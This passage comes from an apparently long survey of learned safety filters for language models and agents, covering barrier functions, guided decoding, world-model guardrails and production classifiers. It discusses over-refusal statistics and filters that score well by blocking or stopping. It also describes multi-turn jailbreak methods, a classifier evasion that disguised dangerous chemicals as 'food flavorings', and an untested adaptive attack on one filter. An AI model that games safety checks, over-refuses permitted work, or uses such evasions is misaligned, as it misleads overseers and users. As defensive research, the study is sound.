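- **The hidden states contain everything relevant.** The critic described below works with hidden states, so these must determine the costs and the next state exactly as the text does.
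- **The costs are well behaved.** They must be bounded and never negative, and neither they nor the transitions may change in certain abrupt ways as the hidden state varies.

As with CBF-LLM, the guarantee covers only a model's scores, in this case the sum of the cost model's ratings.

### Why the measured rates were 91% and 100%

Finding the optimal policy would require comparing every possible answer, so InferenceGuard searches instead. The language model writes 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, and the program rejects those that go over budget. A critic network with about 0.7 billion parameters predicts which of the others will go over budget later and how helpful the finished answers will be. Like V in BRT-Align, the critic learns from answers the language model wrote without a filter. The program keeps the best 32 continuations and repeats the process to build an answer of up to 128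 tokens.

If all 128 continuations fail, the program bars the tokens they used at each position and tries again. After two rounds, it proceeds with the continuations it has, even if all of them are over budget. So the program can output an answer that the theorem rules out.

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety research. In the table, "safe" means a total cost of at most 10.

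| Method | Alpaca-7B: safe | Helpfulness | Seconds | Beaver-7B-v3: safe | Helpfulness | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.89% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Best of 200 answers, with budget | 60.07% | 7.51 | 58 | 97.76% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beam search, with budget | 58.89% | 8.29 | 39 | 97.36% | 10.31 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
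| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

Most of the difference between Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B-v3 arises because only Beaver-7B-v3 has had safety training, and a search can only choose among continuations that the language model produces. If one continuation in twenty is acceptable, the chance that 128 independent attempts all fail is about 0.1%. If only one in a hundred is acceptable, that chance is 28%, and it is still 8% with 256 attempts. For many prompts, Alpaca-7B evidently almost never gives an acceptable answer. On Beaver-7B-v3, ordinary search with a budget already reached 97%, and InferenceGuard took no longer than beam search, probably because it rarely needed a second round.

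The search and the evaluation use the same cost model, so the rates measure how often the search found a response that this model rates as safe. A program could reach 100% on Alpaca-7B too by returning a fixed refusal with a known low cost whenever the second round fails. This would require no theorem about optimal policies, but it would make the responses somewhat less helpful.

A measured rate of 100% also does not establish a probability of 1. If Ji and colleagues used all 3,400 prompts in the test set and saw no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 0.1%, at 95% confidence. The prompts did not include jailbreaks, and Ji and colleagues leave open whether their guarantees would hold against them.

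On V100 graphics cards, which were already old at the time, an answer took 39 to 71 seconds instead of about one.

### A guarantee about the average

LARA, by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, promises less. It limits the *expected* cost, which is the average over prompts and answers. The program scores each answer with

reward − λ · cost,

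where λ is the price of harm. Many earlier methods use a score of this kind, but their users set λ by hand. LARA calculates it from a small set of calibration prompts. The average cost can only fall as λ rises, so a simple binary search finds the lowest price at which the average stays within the limit.

The calculation assumes that the model's probability for each answer y changes from P(y) to a value proportional to

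P(y) · exp( (reward − λ · cost) / β ),

where β sets how closely the result must follow the original model. Suppose there are two equally likely answers, a harmful one with reward 2 and cost 1, and a harmless one with reward 1 and cost 0. With β = 1 and λ = 0, the program gives the harmful answer 73% of the time. To bring the average cost down to 0.1, λ must be about 3.2. The program then meets its constraint, and one answer in ten is still harmful. InferenceGuard's budget would apply to every single answer.

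Chittepu and colleagues prove that the λ calculated from a small sample is close to the correct one, provided that the calibration prompts resemble those in use and that rewards and costs are bounded. But the bound on the error is very loose. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, λ at most 2, and β equal to 1, getting just one of the bound's terms below 0.1 takes about 670 billion sampled answers per prompt. The theorem therefore shows that the method converges, but it can't guarantee an accurate λ from a calibration of realistic size.

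The theory behind LARA describes probabilities of complete answers, so it fits methods such as best-of-N, which generates several complete answers and picks the one with the highest score. Even best-of-N only approximates the formula above. To apply the same probabilities token by token, a program would have to average over every possible continuation of every candidate token. Grammar filters have the same problem. Chittepu and colleagues therefore call LARA a "principled dual-calibrated heuristic" when a token-level decoder uses its score.

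In tests with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, best-of-N with the calculated λ met the limit on average cost. Lower values of λ exceeded the limit, and higher values made the answers less helpful than necessary. For Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-N with the calculated λ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that don't change the model's weights, but Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better. The three token-level decoders produced less helpful answers than the original model. The strongest of the three uses a value function to predict the finished answer's score, while the other two score the unfinished text, which is some evidence that lookahead helps.

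These results come from reward and cost models that other researchers had trained. When GPT-4o-mini graded the same answers, best-of-N was about equally harmless whether λ was zero, the calculated value or well above it. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini doesn't properly separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two have a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. That may be right, but increasing the penalty for harm should still have made the answers visibly less harmful. Another possibility is that λ mostly changes features that affect the specialised models' scores but not another judge's.

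## How do learned filters work over conversations and agent actions?

Filters that act on tokens or hidden states have to run inside the program that runs the language model. A filter that treats a whole message or action as one step can run outside that program, so it also works with models whose weights are secret. It can look much further ahead in a few steps, since one step may be an entire reply. But the dynamics are no longer known, because nobody can write down what a user will type next or what a click will do to a computer, so the filter has to learn them from examples.

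### A barrier over the turns of a conversation

Some chatbots refuse a harmful request when it arrives in a single message but comply at the end of a long conversation. The attacker starts with harmless questions and gradually works toward the harmful request, so that each message looks like a natural continuation of the last. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) introduces a filter that predicts whether the reply to each new message would be harmful and, if so, blocks the message before the chatbot receives it.

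An existing embedding model turns message k into a vector u(k) of 768 numbers. A small neural network f then updates the state x, another vector of 768 numbers that summarises the conversation so far:

x(k) = f(x(k−1), u(k)), with x(0) = 0.

During training, a second network predicts the embedding of the chatbot's reply from x(k) and u(k), so the state has to retain whatever helps to predict replies. A third network forecasts how a judge, GPT-4o, would score the reply for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counts as harmful. From this forecast the filter computes a margin,

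m(x, u) = probability of the likeliest score from 1 to 4 − probability of a 5,

and blocks the message if m is at or below a threshold η. (The paper uses the opposite sign.) If the forecast gives 40% to a score of 1 and 30% to a 5, the margin is 0.1. If the 70% for safe scores were spread evenly over 1 to 4, the margin would be −0.125, and the filter would block the message even though a safe reply was more likely than not.

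The state contains only what the user has written, because f never receives the replies. This makes the filter easy to use with different chatbots. Hu and colleagues trained it on 5,327 hostile conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, 2,254 of which had ended in a harmful reply, and then used it on other models without retraining. But the filter can't distinguish a chatbot that has just refused from one that has already given part of a dangerous answer. *One Turn Too Late*, a defence presented at ICML, also takes the reply into account. It looks for the earliest turn at which delivering the reply would, together with everything said before, give the user enough to do harm.

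### The worst next message

The barrier function comes from considering every message the user might plausibly send next:

h(x) = min over messages u of m(x, u) − η.

When h is above 0, no plausible message would get a harmful reply at the next turn. Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if h is above 0 at every turn and would still be above 0 after any other message the user could have sent. They treat the user as an opponent, as Bajcsy and Fisac do in their proposal, and assume that the networks' forecasts are correct.

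Nobody can compute a minimum over all plausible messages, so the paper assumes that the messages in recorded attacks are the worst possible ones, both for the current turn and for the next. This assumption doesn't hold for real attacks, which work by starting mildly. In one recorded conversation, the margins for the first two messages were 0.56 and 0.62, about as far from the worst case as they could be.

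A filter that can refuse any message doesn't need this theorem, though. If the margin m is always right, blocking every message with a negative margin prevents all harmful replies, even in a state where most messages would get one. The filter does this when it runs, computing m for each message it receives and never computing h.

Invariance enters only during training, through an extra loss:

loss = average over turns k up to K − κ of max(0, η − m(x(k), u(k+1))).

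K is the number of turns in the conversation and κ is the number of turns left out at the end, usually three. In a six-turn attack, the loss penalises low margins for messages 2 to 4 and ignores the last two, on the assumption that the conversation was still safe until then. Against GPT-3.5-turbo with η = 0, adding this loss cut the success rate of one attack method from 38.5% to 13.5%, but the rates for two others fell only from 55.5% to 43.0% and from 70.5% to 65.5%. It isn't obvious why the loss helps, since it can only push margins up, which by itself would make the filter more lenient. Perhaps rating early messages as clearly safe helps the network separate them from the late ones.

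### What the dialogue filter blocks

The main test used 200 harmful requests and three published methods for building hostile conversations. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded without the filter and with it at η = 0.001. The last column gives the share of questions refused on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Chatbot | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Refusals on XSTest |
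|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0 → 3.5 | 56.5 → 26.0 | 72.5 → 32.5 | 0.4 → 2.6 |
| o1 | 51.0 → 9.0 | 44.5 → 28.0 | 53.0 → 21.0 | 3.9 → 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 → 4.0 | 21.5 → 12.0 | 9.5 → 4.5 | 5.2 → 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5 → 4.0 | 45.0 → 18.0 | 40.5 → 15.0 | 7.8 → 9.6 |

In a later test on GPT-5, the filter lowered the three attacks' success rates from about 35% to between 4% and 15%, but raised refusals on XSTest from 5.2% to 12.2%. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 less, lowering Crescendo's success rate from 37% to 30%.

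The filter sharply lowers scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though the refusal figures show little harm. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 66.0 to 46.7 because the evaluation counts a blocked question as a wrong answer. Five chatbots all lost 28% or 29% of their correct answers, which makes sense for a filter that reads only the user's side of the conversation. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to general-knowledge questions that the filter was not trained on, since every conversation in its training data was an attack.

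With η = 0, the MMLU score falls by only a point or two, but much of the protection is lost: 48.5% of Crescendo attacks and 64.5% of Opposite-day attacks on GPT-4o still succeed. A change of 0.001 in the threshold matters this much because many margins are tiny. In the conversation above, the margin dropped to 0.001 at the third message, rose to 0.22 at the fifth, and was −0.0002 for the message that got the harmful reply. The paper recommends η = 0.0005 as a compromise, but its results at that setting cover only ActorAttack, the method the filter handles best.

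The filter seems to learn something general about such conversations. A version trained without ActorAttack or Opposite-day examples still reduced ActorAttack's success rate against Llama-3-8B from 42.5% to 17.5% and Opposite-day's from 40.5% to 15.0%. Later works that test against the published filter include *TRACE* (2026), a defence for long conversations that uses it as a baseline on Llama-3.1-8B.

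It is less clear how well the filter would resist an attacker who knows about it. Hu and colleagues tested an attacker who writes three versions of each message and sends the one with the lowest margin. Attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo then succeeded 43.5% of the time instead of 43.0%. But the filter is most likely to block the version with the lowest margin. An attacker trying to get past it would send the version with the highest margin, which the paper doesn't test.

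### Failure measured in the world

A conversation filter can always block a message, and nothing gets worse while the user writes another. An agent that acts in the world may not be able to stop and wait safely. ReGuard, the filter by Pandya and colleagues that replaces an agent's unsafe actions, therefore learns both when to raise an alarm and what to do next.

Its definition of failure uses a margin ℓ, a physical or financial quantity such as the distance from a car to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The agent receives only a written description of the world, so the state z is tokenised text, but the simulator computes ℓ from what really happened rather than from the text.

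For each action a, ReGuard estimates the value Q(z, a) of taking that action now and the best available actions from then on:

Q(z, a) = (1 − δ) · ℓ(next) + δ · min { ℓ(next), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }.

Here ℓ(next) is the margin after the action, z′ is the next state, and the discount factor δ is 0.99. BRT-Align leaves out the maximum over a′. With the maximum included, a negative Q means that even the best recovery would fail.

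ReGuard needs no separate network for its monitor or fallback policy, because both use the scores that a language model already produces for each token. Training turns these scores into Q-values. In the driving test, the agent answers A, B or C to steer right, straight or left. If ReGuard's scores for the three letters are −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, its monitor rejects A and accepts B and C. If the agent proposes B, the monitor lets it through. If the agent proposes A, the fallback policy replaces it with C, the highest-scoring answer.

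Pandya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model tried actions in a simulator, received the resulting margins, and adjusted its scores to fit the equation above more closely. For the driving task, they added a term for reaching the end of the track, so Q is positive only if the car can get there without failing.

### Driving from a written description

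The car moves at a constant speed on a track with two round obstacles, and hitting one or leaving the track counts as failure. The first test measured the quality of ReGuard's fallback policy by having each model drive alone.

| Driver | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with full access to the state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model rewarded for copying that network | 81.9% | 16.2% |
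| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model rewarded by another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

Even with exact coordinates, the small network failed 13.2% of the time, so failure was probably unavoidable from some starting positions. ReGuard read a description instead of the coordinates and failed only about six percentage points more often. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative, since ReGuard was trained on this track and GPT-5 had to answer with almost no reasoning.

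The fourth row is better evidence for training on outcomes. A language model set that driver's reward by judging whether each action would keep the car safe, and its judgements were often wrong. Replacing them with the simulator's measurements and adding lookahead raised the success rate from 44.4% to 77.3%.

ReGuard's monitor is weaker than its driving. It accepted 99% of the actions from which its fallback could recover, but rejected only 56% of those from which the fallback failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. Its F1 score (a common measure of a classifier's accuracy) was 0.99, but this measures how well it recognises situations in which some action could still keep the car safe, as judged by the network with full access to the state. It doesn't measure how well ReGuard judges individual actions.

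Overestimating the fallback is dangerous in a safety filter because it lets through actions from which the fallback can't recover. The filter theorem requires a monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback will work, but this monitor let through 44% of the unrecoverable actions. As a monitor, GPT-5 caught 92% of the unrecoverable actions but accepted only 2% of the recoverable ones, so it would have overridden the agent nearly all the time.

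### Why stopping looks safe

In the next test, ReGuard filtered the actions of three Llama models of different sizes. Without retraining, it had the highest success rate with all three. The competing filter was Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, which Pandya and colleagues retrained on 200,000 driving examples. It predicted whether the next step would cause a failure and, if so, stopped the car.

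The competing filter had the lowest failure rate, but its success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected agents. The simulation ended when the filter signaled a stop, and a run that ended early counted as neither a success nor a failure, even though a real car moving at 10 m/s would have hit the obstacle.

Giving this monitor a good fallback barely improved the success rate. The second driver in the table completed 81.9% of its runs when it drove from the start, but as the fallback for the Llama Guard copy, it usually took over too late to prevent failure.

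A monitor that checks only the next step can raise the alarm too late for any steering to keep the car on the track. The car has a turning radius of 12 m and travels 5 m between steering decisions. If it drives straight at the edge, it needs at least 12 m to turn parallel to it, but the monitor raises the alarm only when the edge is within 5 m. The fallback needs a monitor that raises the alarm while the fallback still has room to turn, and learning both from the same Q-values provides one.

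Whether refusal is a safe fallback therefore depends on what happens while the agent does nothing. A chatbot can safely decline to answer, and software can safely block a payment. But the household agent in the ProbGuard example, which had put water on to boil and left the kitchen, would make matters worse by refusing to act. So would an agent that had moved half of a company's files to a new server and deleted the originals.

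### A shopping cart and a simulated driver

In the shopping test, the agent was given a web page with a cart that exceeded its $50 budget and could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard got seven of eight carts under budget, compared with five for the untrained 1B model. GPT-4o also got seven under budget, without training for the task.

The test has too few carts to distinguish a true success rate of 50% from one of 99%. The task is also easier than it sounds, since a short program could solve every solvable cart by removing the five most expensive items. The test does show that the training method works on web page text, where the margin is the budget minus the cart total.

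In the third test, ReGuard wrote a sentence of advice, and a simulated human driver, played by Llama-3.1-8B, decided how to steer. When ReGuard gave advice only if its monitor raised an alarm, failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% and successes rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. It gave advice at 62.1% of the steps. With a stubborn driver, which did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%.

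ReGuard's prompt contained the correct action, computed by the network with full access to the state, and instructions on how to convince the stubborn driver, so the test measures the timing and wording of its advice. A companion experiment suggests that training added little to the wording. When the adviser spoke at every step to the cooperative driver, the failure rate was 16.6% with the untrained 1B model and 15.1% with ReGuard. Most of the improvement probably came from passing on the correct action. The difference was larger with the stubborn driver, at 56.7% against 46.5%.

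The cooperative driver failed in 15.1% of runs with constant advice and in 25.4% when the monitor triggered the advice, so the monitor must have missed some moments when advice mattered.

With a real driver, it would also be a problem that the training rewards whatever wording makes the person steer correctly, whether or not it is true. Saying "this is very urgent" does no harm on a track with two obstacles, but an adviser trained the same way to protect someone's savings might learn to exaggerate.

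### The need for a simulator

ReGuard has to fail many times in training to learn to avoid failure. Training the driving version took 400,000 iterations and 66 hours on one graphics card. The adviser took 80 hours and the shopping version 150 hours, while the small network that drives from exact coordinates needed one hour. A car can crash any number of times on a toy track, but a filter can't be trained by emptying real bank accounts. It would need a simulator of banks, shops and their customers, which would have its own errors. Pandya and colleagues name this as a limitation.

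They also name the fixed definition of failure as a limitation. An engineer can change an AgentSpec rule by editing a line of text, whereas ReGuard's training builds the definition into the weights. A shop that wanted to forbid certain products as well as overspending would need a new margin and another training run. Some failures, such as an email that reveals something told in confidence, have no obvious margin.

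### World models in place of simulators

Several systems from 2026 replace the simulator with a *world model*, which predicts what an action will do to the environment. They protect agents that operate computers, phones or software tools by judging whether the predicted consequences look dangerous. None of them learns a safety value function as ReGuard does.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model for both jobs. Its motivating example is an agent that upgrades an operating system's Python version to get a program running. The program then runs, but other parts of the system that depend on the old version stop working. For each proposed action, the SafePred world model receives a text version of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, recent steps and a list of safety policies. It describes the next screen in words and estimates the action's effect on the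 rest of the task. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable. If the predicted policy violations add up to too much risk, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

In tests with an agent based on GPT-4o, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed the policies from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP, a benchmark of web pages with hostile instructions planted in them. Task success rose from 63.1% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, an earlier system that judges only the present situation, reached 92.9% compliance and 76.2% success. On the 100 tasks of OS-Harm, which covers ordinary office programs as well as attacks, SafePred raised compliance from 87% to 99% and success from 22% to 35%.

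The evidence that looking further ahead helped is thinner. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involve long-term risks. Without SafePred, the agent obeyed the policies in 41 of them and completed 10. With SafePred, it obeyed the policies in all 44. The paper reports a 35% success rate with SafePred on these tasks, but that is the figure for all 100 tasks, and the paper's other numbers imply 11 of 44, or 25%. When long-term prediction was removed from SafePred, the agent again obeyed the policies in 41 tasks and completed 10. Most of SafePred's overall gain must therefore come from elsewhere, probably from the explanations that help the agent find a better action.

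*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) protects agents that operate phones. Its model first screens the user's instruction. Then, before every tap, it predicts the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. With SeerGuard, an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 0.191 to 0.596 on a benchmark of phone tasks, using a score that combines refusing dangerous operations with completing harmless ones.

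Real examples of dangerous taps are scarce, so Yu and colleagues had a language model invent some for 100 popular apps. In one of them, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt, and the agent's click on the checkout button is labelled "unsafe" because it leads to an unauthorised payment. A filter that learns from such labels may block what the user asked for, even if its world model makes perfect predictions.

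The systems differ most in what they do after an alarm. SeerGuard ends the task. SafePred lets the agent try again, and so does the guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), which evaluates the current action without predicting its consequences and returns a short explanation when it blocks one. The agent then proposes a revised action from the same state. This is often better than a refusal and needs no trained fallback policy, but it assumes that the state won't change before the retry, which is usually true of a web page. It also assumes that the agent can propose a safe action, whereas ReGuard provides the action itself.

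### A small and fast world model

Asking a large language model about every action is slow, so *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size state after each step instead of rereading the whole history. The network predicts the next state as a vector rather than in words, and uses it to compute one score for immediate danger and another for risk that is building up, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link.

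To train the second score, Lin and colleagues label the steps before a recorded hazard. A step that comes n steps before it gets the target

exp(−(n − 1)/ρ),

and steps too far back get 0. With ρ = 3, for example, the targets for the last three steps before the hazard are 0.51, 0.72 and 1. These numbers say how soon similar runs went wrong. Like BRT-Align's values, they don't say whether the agent could still have turned back.

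DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of slowly developing risks, it intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 3.7% of the safe ones. Both percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. Lin and colleagues tested SafePred on the same runs. It caught 37.0% of the unsafe ones, flagged 44.4% of the safe ones, and took 7.7 seconds per check. Unlike SafePred, DreamGuard was trained on SafetyDrift.

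DreamGuard sets its alarm thresholds so that only a small share of a set of safe runs would trigger an alarm. This calibration is valid for runs that resemble those in the set. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, the same thresholds flagged 29.4% of the safe runs. In a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 72.9% and kept task performance at 90.4%, the best balance among the guardrails compared. DreamGuard does not offer replacement actions, which Lin and colleagues leave to future work.

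### Does the prediction make the agent safer?

A guardrail with a world model may improve safety because its predictions lead the agent to better actions, or only because its alarms keep the agent from doing much. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by comparing agents with no predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction, and agents that had to pass every action through a gate controlled by the predictions.

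The table compares using no predictions with using the gate. The first two columns give scores from 0 to 100 on office-type tasks with access rules. The last column gives the percentage of simulated household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Agent | Obeying the rules | Completing the office tasks | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
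| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The gate made all four agents obey the rules more often on the office tasks, but only one of them on the household tasks. It also multiplied the number of tokens per office task by 6.3. Optional predictions helped little, and two of the agents obeyed the rules less often with them than without them on the office tasks.

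One problem is that the predictions are unreliable. In recorded runs, several world models detected risks in the next action but missed many that came a few actions later. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly high because most actions are harmless, so a model that predicts no danger is usually right.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions given to the gate for Qwen3.5-27B. Replacing their content with irrelevant text raised the score for obeying the rules by another 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. With inverted predictions, the agent scored 90.1 for obeying the rules, higher than with the real ones, but only 13.7 for completing the tasks. An agent can break few rules by doing very little, which is much how the Llama Guard copy achieved its low failure rate on the driving track.

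They also tried a gate that ran each action in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the environment, and checked the actual result instead of a prediction. The agent scored 84.7 for obeying the rules, about the same as the 85.1 it had reached with the world model's predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. As with the car 5 m from the edge of the track, knowing the exact next state was not enough, because it doesn't show whether the agent will still have a safe way to finish the task.

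## What does the control framing add to classifiers and guided decoding?

Nearly every learned safety filter depends on a classifier that scores text, hidden states or actions. Researchers guided language models with classifiers before anyone treated a classifier as a barrier function, and AI companies use classifiers to guard their chatbots today. The control framing is useful only if it can do something these simpler methods can't, or do the same thing better.

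### Guided decoding

In 2021 Yang and Klein published *FUDGE*, a method for making a language model write text with a chosen property, such as a formal tone. Its classifier estimates c(text), the probability that an unfinished text will have the property once it is complete. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein gave every beginning of a text the label of the whole. During generation, the program reweights each candidate token t by this estimate:

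Q(t) = P(t) · c(text ⊕ t) / c(text).

This is Bayes' rule, and grammar filters such as Ctrl-G use the same formula. If c is exact, the rule comes with a guarantee. Multiplying the formula over all the tokens of a text cancels every intermediate c and leaves

Q(finished text) = P(finished text) · c(finished text) / c(opening).

For a finished text, c is either 1 or 0, so a text without the property gets a probability of zero. The other texts keep their relative probabilities, which a token mask does not ensure. FUDGE therefore had a conditional guarantee two years before the first control-theoretic papers on language models. With an imperfect classifier, though, FUDGE only makes low-scoring tokens less likely, while a mask removes them.

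*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal et al., 2023) replaced the yes-or-no property with a reward. A scorer predicts the average reward R that the finished answer will receive, and the program multiplies P(t) by exp(λ · R(text ⊕ t)), where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. RE-Control later adjusted the model's hidden states to increase the same kind of value function. In the next table, the reward is 1 for an acceptable text and 0 otherwise, so R equals c.

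| Token | Model's probability | c with this token added | FUDGE | Controlled Decoding, λ = 5 | Mask below c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.4 |

FUDGE still samples A about a third of the time. If c is exact, this does no harm, because later steps will steer the text into the 40% of continuations that turn out well.

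Controlled Decoding also has a blockwise best-of-K version, which draws K short blocks and keeps the best one. Miyaoka and Inoue used this method for comparison. The same idea applied to whole answers is *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model writes N answers, a scorer rates them, and the user sees the best. It needs only finished answers from the model.

Best-of-N limits how far the output distribution moves from the model's own, while a barrier filter limits which tokens can be output. If no two answers get the same score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of best-of-N from the model's distribution is exactly ln N − (N − 1)/N for any scorer, which is 0.64 for N = 4. But if nine in ten of the model's answers are unacceptable, all four will be unacceptable 66% of the time. A barrier filter that masks tokens never lets through one that its classifier rejects, but the divergence at each step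 is −ln S, where S is the total probability the model gives to the permitted tokens, and this grows without limit as S shrinks.

### What laboratories run

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first production-style system. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model generates it. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

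*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past a classifier that checked only the model's answers by having the model disguise them, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Without the prompt, the classifier couldn't detect the disguise, so in control terms its state was incomplete. The replacement evaluates the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 before. At the old rate they would have found about 4, so chance could explain the difference.

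The version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has two stages. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden states, scores every exchange during generation. About 5.5% of exchanges go to a second classifier, a fine-tuned small language model, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. In a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability but no single strategy that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

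The training of the probe differs from that of most control filters in a revealing way. Suppose two answers share a harmless beginning and only one goes on to cause harm. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for that beginning towards 50%. For FUDGE this is the correct forecast, but Cunningham and colleagues treat it as an error, because the beginning is harmless. They therefore weight each token's training loss by

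exp(score of token) / sum over all tokens of exp(score of token).

If an early token has a score of −3 and a later one has a score of 3, the early token gets only 0.25% of the weight. The probe can then rate the early token as harmless without penalty, even when the answer later becomes harmful. BarrierSteer, by contrast, labels every token of a harmful answer as unsafe.

Anthropic's choice makes sense for a system that can stop at any token. A car needs early warning because it has momentum, but a program can just withhold the rest of an answer. An early alarm would mostly block answers that would have turned out harmless.

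Google also uses misuse probes in its public chatbot, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed them. The paper covers prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and a prompted language model classifies the cases in between. When the language model handled about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either did separately. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, so the team designed a version that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. This way, a short harmful passage still affects the score of a long text. These techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

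OpenAI uses a cascade as well. Cunningham and colleagues describe its first stage as a fast filter that recognises high-risk topics such as biology.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying the model's abilities, and developing frontier AI. When one fires in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Software that calls the model directly receives a refusal by default, but its developers can choose the same fallback. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the biology classifiers check both requests and outputs, and now fall back to Opus 5. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also lists extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

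This arrangement has a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule, so it is a safety filter in the sense of Hsu and colleagues. It also shows how a good fallback lets the designer set a more sensitive monitor. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, so up to 5% may have involved one. That rate would be hard to accept if each fallback were an outright refusal.

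But none of these safeguards, as their makers describe them, uses a barrier function or a learned safety value function. Laboratories don't publish everything they run, so one may still use such a filter. The nearest reported case is the first version of Fable 5's safeguard on frontier AI development. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a summary of the original system card, the safeguard quietly limited the model's abilities with methods that included steering vectors, and affected about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic has since replaced it with a classifier. The original version aimed to make the model less capable at certain tasks, and there is no sign that it required the model's hidden states to stay in a safe set.

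### Access and cost

Who can use a method depends on the access it requires. Anyone can apply best-of-N or a text classifier to a model behind an API. Masks require next-token probabilities. Probes and steering require hidden states, which usually only the model's owner or a user of an open-weight model can access.

| Method | Access to the model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Finished answers | N answers per request |
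| Text classifiers, Anthropic 2025 | Prompts and answers | 23.7% more computation |
| Probe and classifier, Anthropic 2026 | Reads hidden states | 3.5% of the previous system's extra computation |
| CBF-LLM, γ up to 0.8 | Token probabilities | About 0.14 seconds per token instead of 0.11 |
| BarrierSteer | Reads and changes hidden states | 12% longer generation |
| Activation-LQR | Reads and changes hidden states | 34 tokens per second instead of 47 |

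These figures come from different models and machines, so only the large differences are informative. The probe takes little compute because the model has already computed the probe's inputs. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

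Laboratories' published systems block or reroute requests rather than steer the model, even though steering can take nearly as little compute and laboratories have all the access it requires. One likely reason is that they already know what to expect from a refusal or an older model's answer. A steered model is in effect a new model, and the laboratory would have to test its answers again.

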